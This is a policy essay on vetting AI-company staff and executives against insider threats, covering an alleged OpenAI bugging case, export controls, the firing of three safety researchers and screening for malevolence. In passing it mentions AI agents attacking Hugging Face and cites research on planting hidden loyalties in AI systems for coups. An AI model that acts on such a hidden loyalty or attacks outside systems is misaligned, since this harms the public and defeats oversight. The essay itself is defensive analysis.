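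The case for vetting is strongest for identity checks, because an employer can establish whether applicants are who they say they are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and that an automated check flags nine of them along with 200 honest people. The employer can ask all 209 to come to an office with their documents. The honest applicants spend a morning on this, and most of the impostors will not turn up. No similar follow-up can clear loyal employees who fail a polygraph. An impostor could still send a stand-in, so the employer also has to check that the person who came to the office is the one who later appears at work.

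A patient spy who gives his real name would pass this check easily, and so would any American employee whom somebody recruits later.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, during what the Financial Times described as a routine check, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The company traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, and contacted the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

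Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge first refused him bail but released him on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing they said they had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and found trade-secret material on his computer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat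 în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.

An ordinary check would have found little against the OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in the office. He had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had interned at Meta and Microsoft, and had lived in California since 2015, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). A clearance investigation would also have asked about foreign travel and contacts. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that he had made 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, but many people visit their home country that often.

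An employer would have learned more from Alfozan's contacts in 2026. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project, and that he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister in August and September. Some of this contact was open, since the minister attended a round-table discussion that Alfozan hosted. If OpenAI had required staff to declare such contacts, a manager could have kept him away from the company's dealings with Saudi Arabia without deciding whether he was disloyal. Lawyers and bankers handle conflicts of interest in much the same way.

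Physical controls would have been simpler. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Alfozan was near the room about six times in September although he had no authority to use it, and that the room had no camera when the device was planted. A door that opened only to approved badges might have kept him out. OpenAI added a camera after finding the recorder, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The camera worked, but perhaps late. Prosecutors date the device to about 28 September, but Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* quotes a court filing that describes recordings made throughout the month.

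Prosecutors also say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with a Saudi AI firm and a Saudi ministry. Giving everyone an assistant that searches internal messages can undo much of the work of dividing a company's secrets among teams. Limiting each person's searches to what their job requires would help, though a product engineer may have good reasons to look up a meeting.

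OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on access to sensitive information. The facts so far support tighter access controls more than they support stricter hiring.

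### What closer vetting could add

Commercial background checks are unlikely to detect a planted job candidate, one of the threats on RAND's list. They mostly look for past misconduct, and an intelligence service would choose a recruit who had none. A government may know that an applicant's former employer is a front company, or that a referee works for a foreign ministry, but private employers usually cannot find this out.

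Advocates also want companies to receive better warnings. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is approaching engineers at an AI company but be unable to pass on a useful warning, because the information is classified and nobody at the company holds a clearance. Gekker and colleagues recommend both government sharing of classified threat intelligence with AI companies and personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Their experts ranked information sharing second in importance among all their priorities, while vetting did not make the top ten.

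The need for warnings justifies clearing a handful of security staff and executives who can act on them, but not thousands of researchers who would never see the intelligence. The case for vetting researchers more closely depends on it finding dangerous people, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Existing government clearances would also be a poor fit, because a top secret investigation can take most of a year and, apart from narrow exceptions, only US citizens are eligible. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, along with every other non-citizen at their companies. It might have excluded Alfozan only briefly, since his lawyer said he had a naturalisation interview on 6 November.

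### An offer from Washington, and a letter

In early June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the memorandum's list of possible help includes "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies do not have to accept. The article welcomes the offer but urges the government to publish a clear, risk-based framework for giving foreign staff sensitive access, which suggests the memorandum had not produced one. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House, but news reports described it as a promise to regulate their own safety, not a vetting scheme.

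A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department gave companies a reason to be wary of the government's interest in their staff. On 12 June it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as sending it abroad. Anthropic cut off its own foreign employees and, because it could not sort its users by nationality, suspended both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those models.

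Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models altogether, according to The Information, a technology news site. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

Such a ban would deprive the companies of many leading researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, using papers accepted by one major conference, and found that about 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of the first group will since have become permanent residents or citizens, so the 38 per cent figure overstates the share a ban would remove.

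A ban on foreign persons would also have missed all three cases. US export rules normally count permanent residents as US persons. Ding became one in 2021, the year before he started copying files, and Alfozan in 2020, five years before OpenAI hired him. The North Koreans claimed to be Americans. The ban would, however, have removed large numbers of harmless researchers on temporary visas.

### Suspicion by origin

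The United States has already tried looking for spies among scientists with foreign ties. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It prosecuted a number of academics, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the campaign in 2022.

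For a 2023 paper, Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people were probably more likely to respond. Still, an AI company that drove away even a small share of its researchers might lose more knowledge to competitors than Ding took.

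American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and often by citizenship. A company can avoid much of this legal risk by deciding whom to vet based on role, so that everyone with standing access to model weights goes through the same check.

Supporters of closer scrutiny have one serious argument about nationality, which is that a government can threaten relatives who live within its reach. But a check could show only who has family abroad, not who would give in to a threat. Companies would do better to rely on two-person approval and to let employees report threats without losing their jobs.

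Nobody has a base rate for AI companies either. Many engineers at these companies are foreign-born, and almost none of them are known to have stolen anything, so a screener would be wrong to conclude from the two named cases that foreign-born engineers are dangerous.

### Three safety researchers leave OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the safety of its models. The company told AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach going beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed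 anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate an attack by its own AI agents on the website Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (AP, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

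Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. All three staffers had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they were fired. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These facts are consistent with retaliation, but also with OpenAI tolerating criticism and firing them for something else.

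None of the reports says that an insider-threat programme identified the three, but the case shows why employees might fear such a programme. Common warning signs include anger at management, disputes with colleagues and unusual contact with outsiders, and a whistle-blower may show all of them. A rule against sharing sensitive information protects secrets from rivals, but managers can also enforce it more strictly against critics. If staff cannot see how the company applies the rule, some will stop talking to evaluators even when the company wants them to talk.

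In November OpenAI let four outside organisations, including METR, begin assessments inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes one of them, Apollo Research, on its terms. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The terms may prevent an assessor from publishing one employee's mistaken claim as fact, but they also give the company some control over what its critics can publish. According to thezvi, former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable.

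California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power to act, but it does not give the same protection to those who tell a private evaluator. A company that wants closer vetting could reduce the risk to dissenters by keeping leak investigators separate from the managers whom the dissenters criticise, and by having someone independent review each dismissal of safety staff.

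### Tests for malevolence

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed screening people for high levels of four traits: psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism, which means a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. They argued that these traits in dictators contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history, and that a malevolent person in control of advanced AI could do even more harm. They wanted researchers to develop tests that people cannot fake, so that institutions could use them to screen candidates for powerful posts.

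Screening for psychopathic traits would produce fewer false alarms per correct detection than searching for spies, because the traits are more common. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 American managers whom their companies had picked for development programmes, and found that eight, or about 4 per cent, reached a score that researchers often use to define psychopathy. The sample was small and not random. At that rate, a test as accurate as the strict polygraph in the earlier example would wrongly fail about five managers for each one it correctly identified, compared with 200 loyal employees for each spy.

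Almost no manager with a high psychopathy score will ever attempt anything catastrophic. The tests are also easy to fake, since most are questionnaires and a manipulative applicant can work out which answers to avoid. Former colleagues and subordinates would probably be better sources because they have seen how the person treats people with less power, though they might hold grudges.

Whoever runs a test for malevolence could use it against rivals in the company, and a manipulative leader would be well placed to do so. Soviet psychiatrists similarly diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. A safer test would examine documented conduct, such as retaliation, fraud or lying to a board, and let the person respond to the evidence.

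Later work on AI and power has focused more on procedure. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. A leader might give an AI system a hidden loyalty to himself, or keep the most capable models for his own use. The paper recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to powerful systems. These measures do not require anyone to diagnose the leader, but his company must adopt them.

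### Founders and executives

No law requires the founder or chief executive of an American AI company to pass a character check before developing a powerful model. The closest requirement applies to companies with classified government contracts, whose senior official normally needs a security clearance. That check protects the government's secrets, so a founder who failed it might lose the company its classified work but could still control everything else it did.

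Other industries have stricter rules. Nevada's regulators investigate casino owners and key executives before granting a licence, and British banks cannot appoint a chief executive without a regulator's approval. In both cases an outside body decides, which matters because an employee on a vetting team will find it hard to reject their own boss.

Boards can already judge executives, but they may be unable to enforce their decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The board may have been wrong about him, but he would probably have been reinstated even if it had been right.

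A company could apply access rules to its executives without giving anyone the power to fire them. Few chief executives need to copy model weights or edit a chatbot's live instructions themselves, so a company could deny them that access with little disruption to their work. They could still order an employee to do either, so both actions would need approval from a second person who reports to somebody else, perhaps a board committee.
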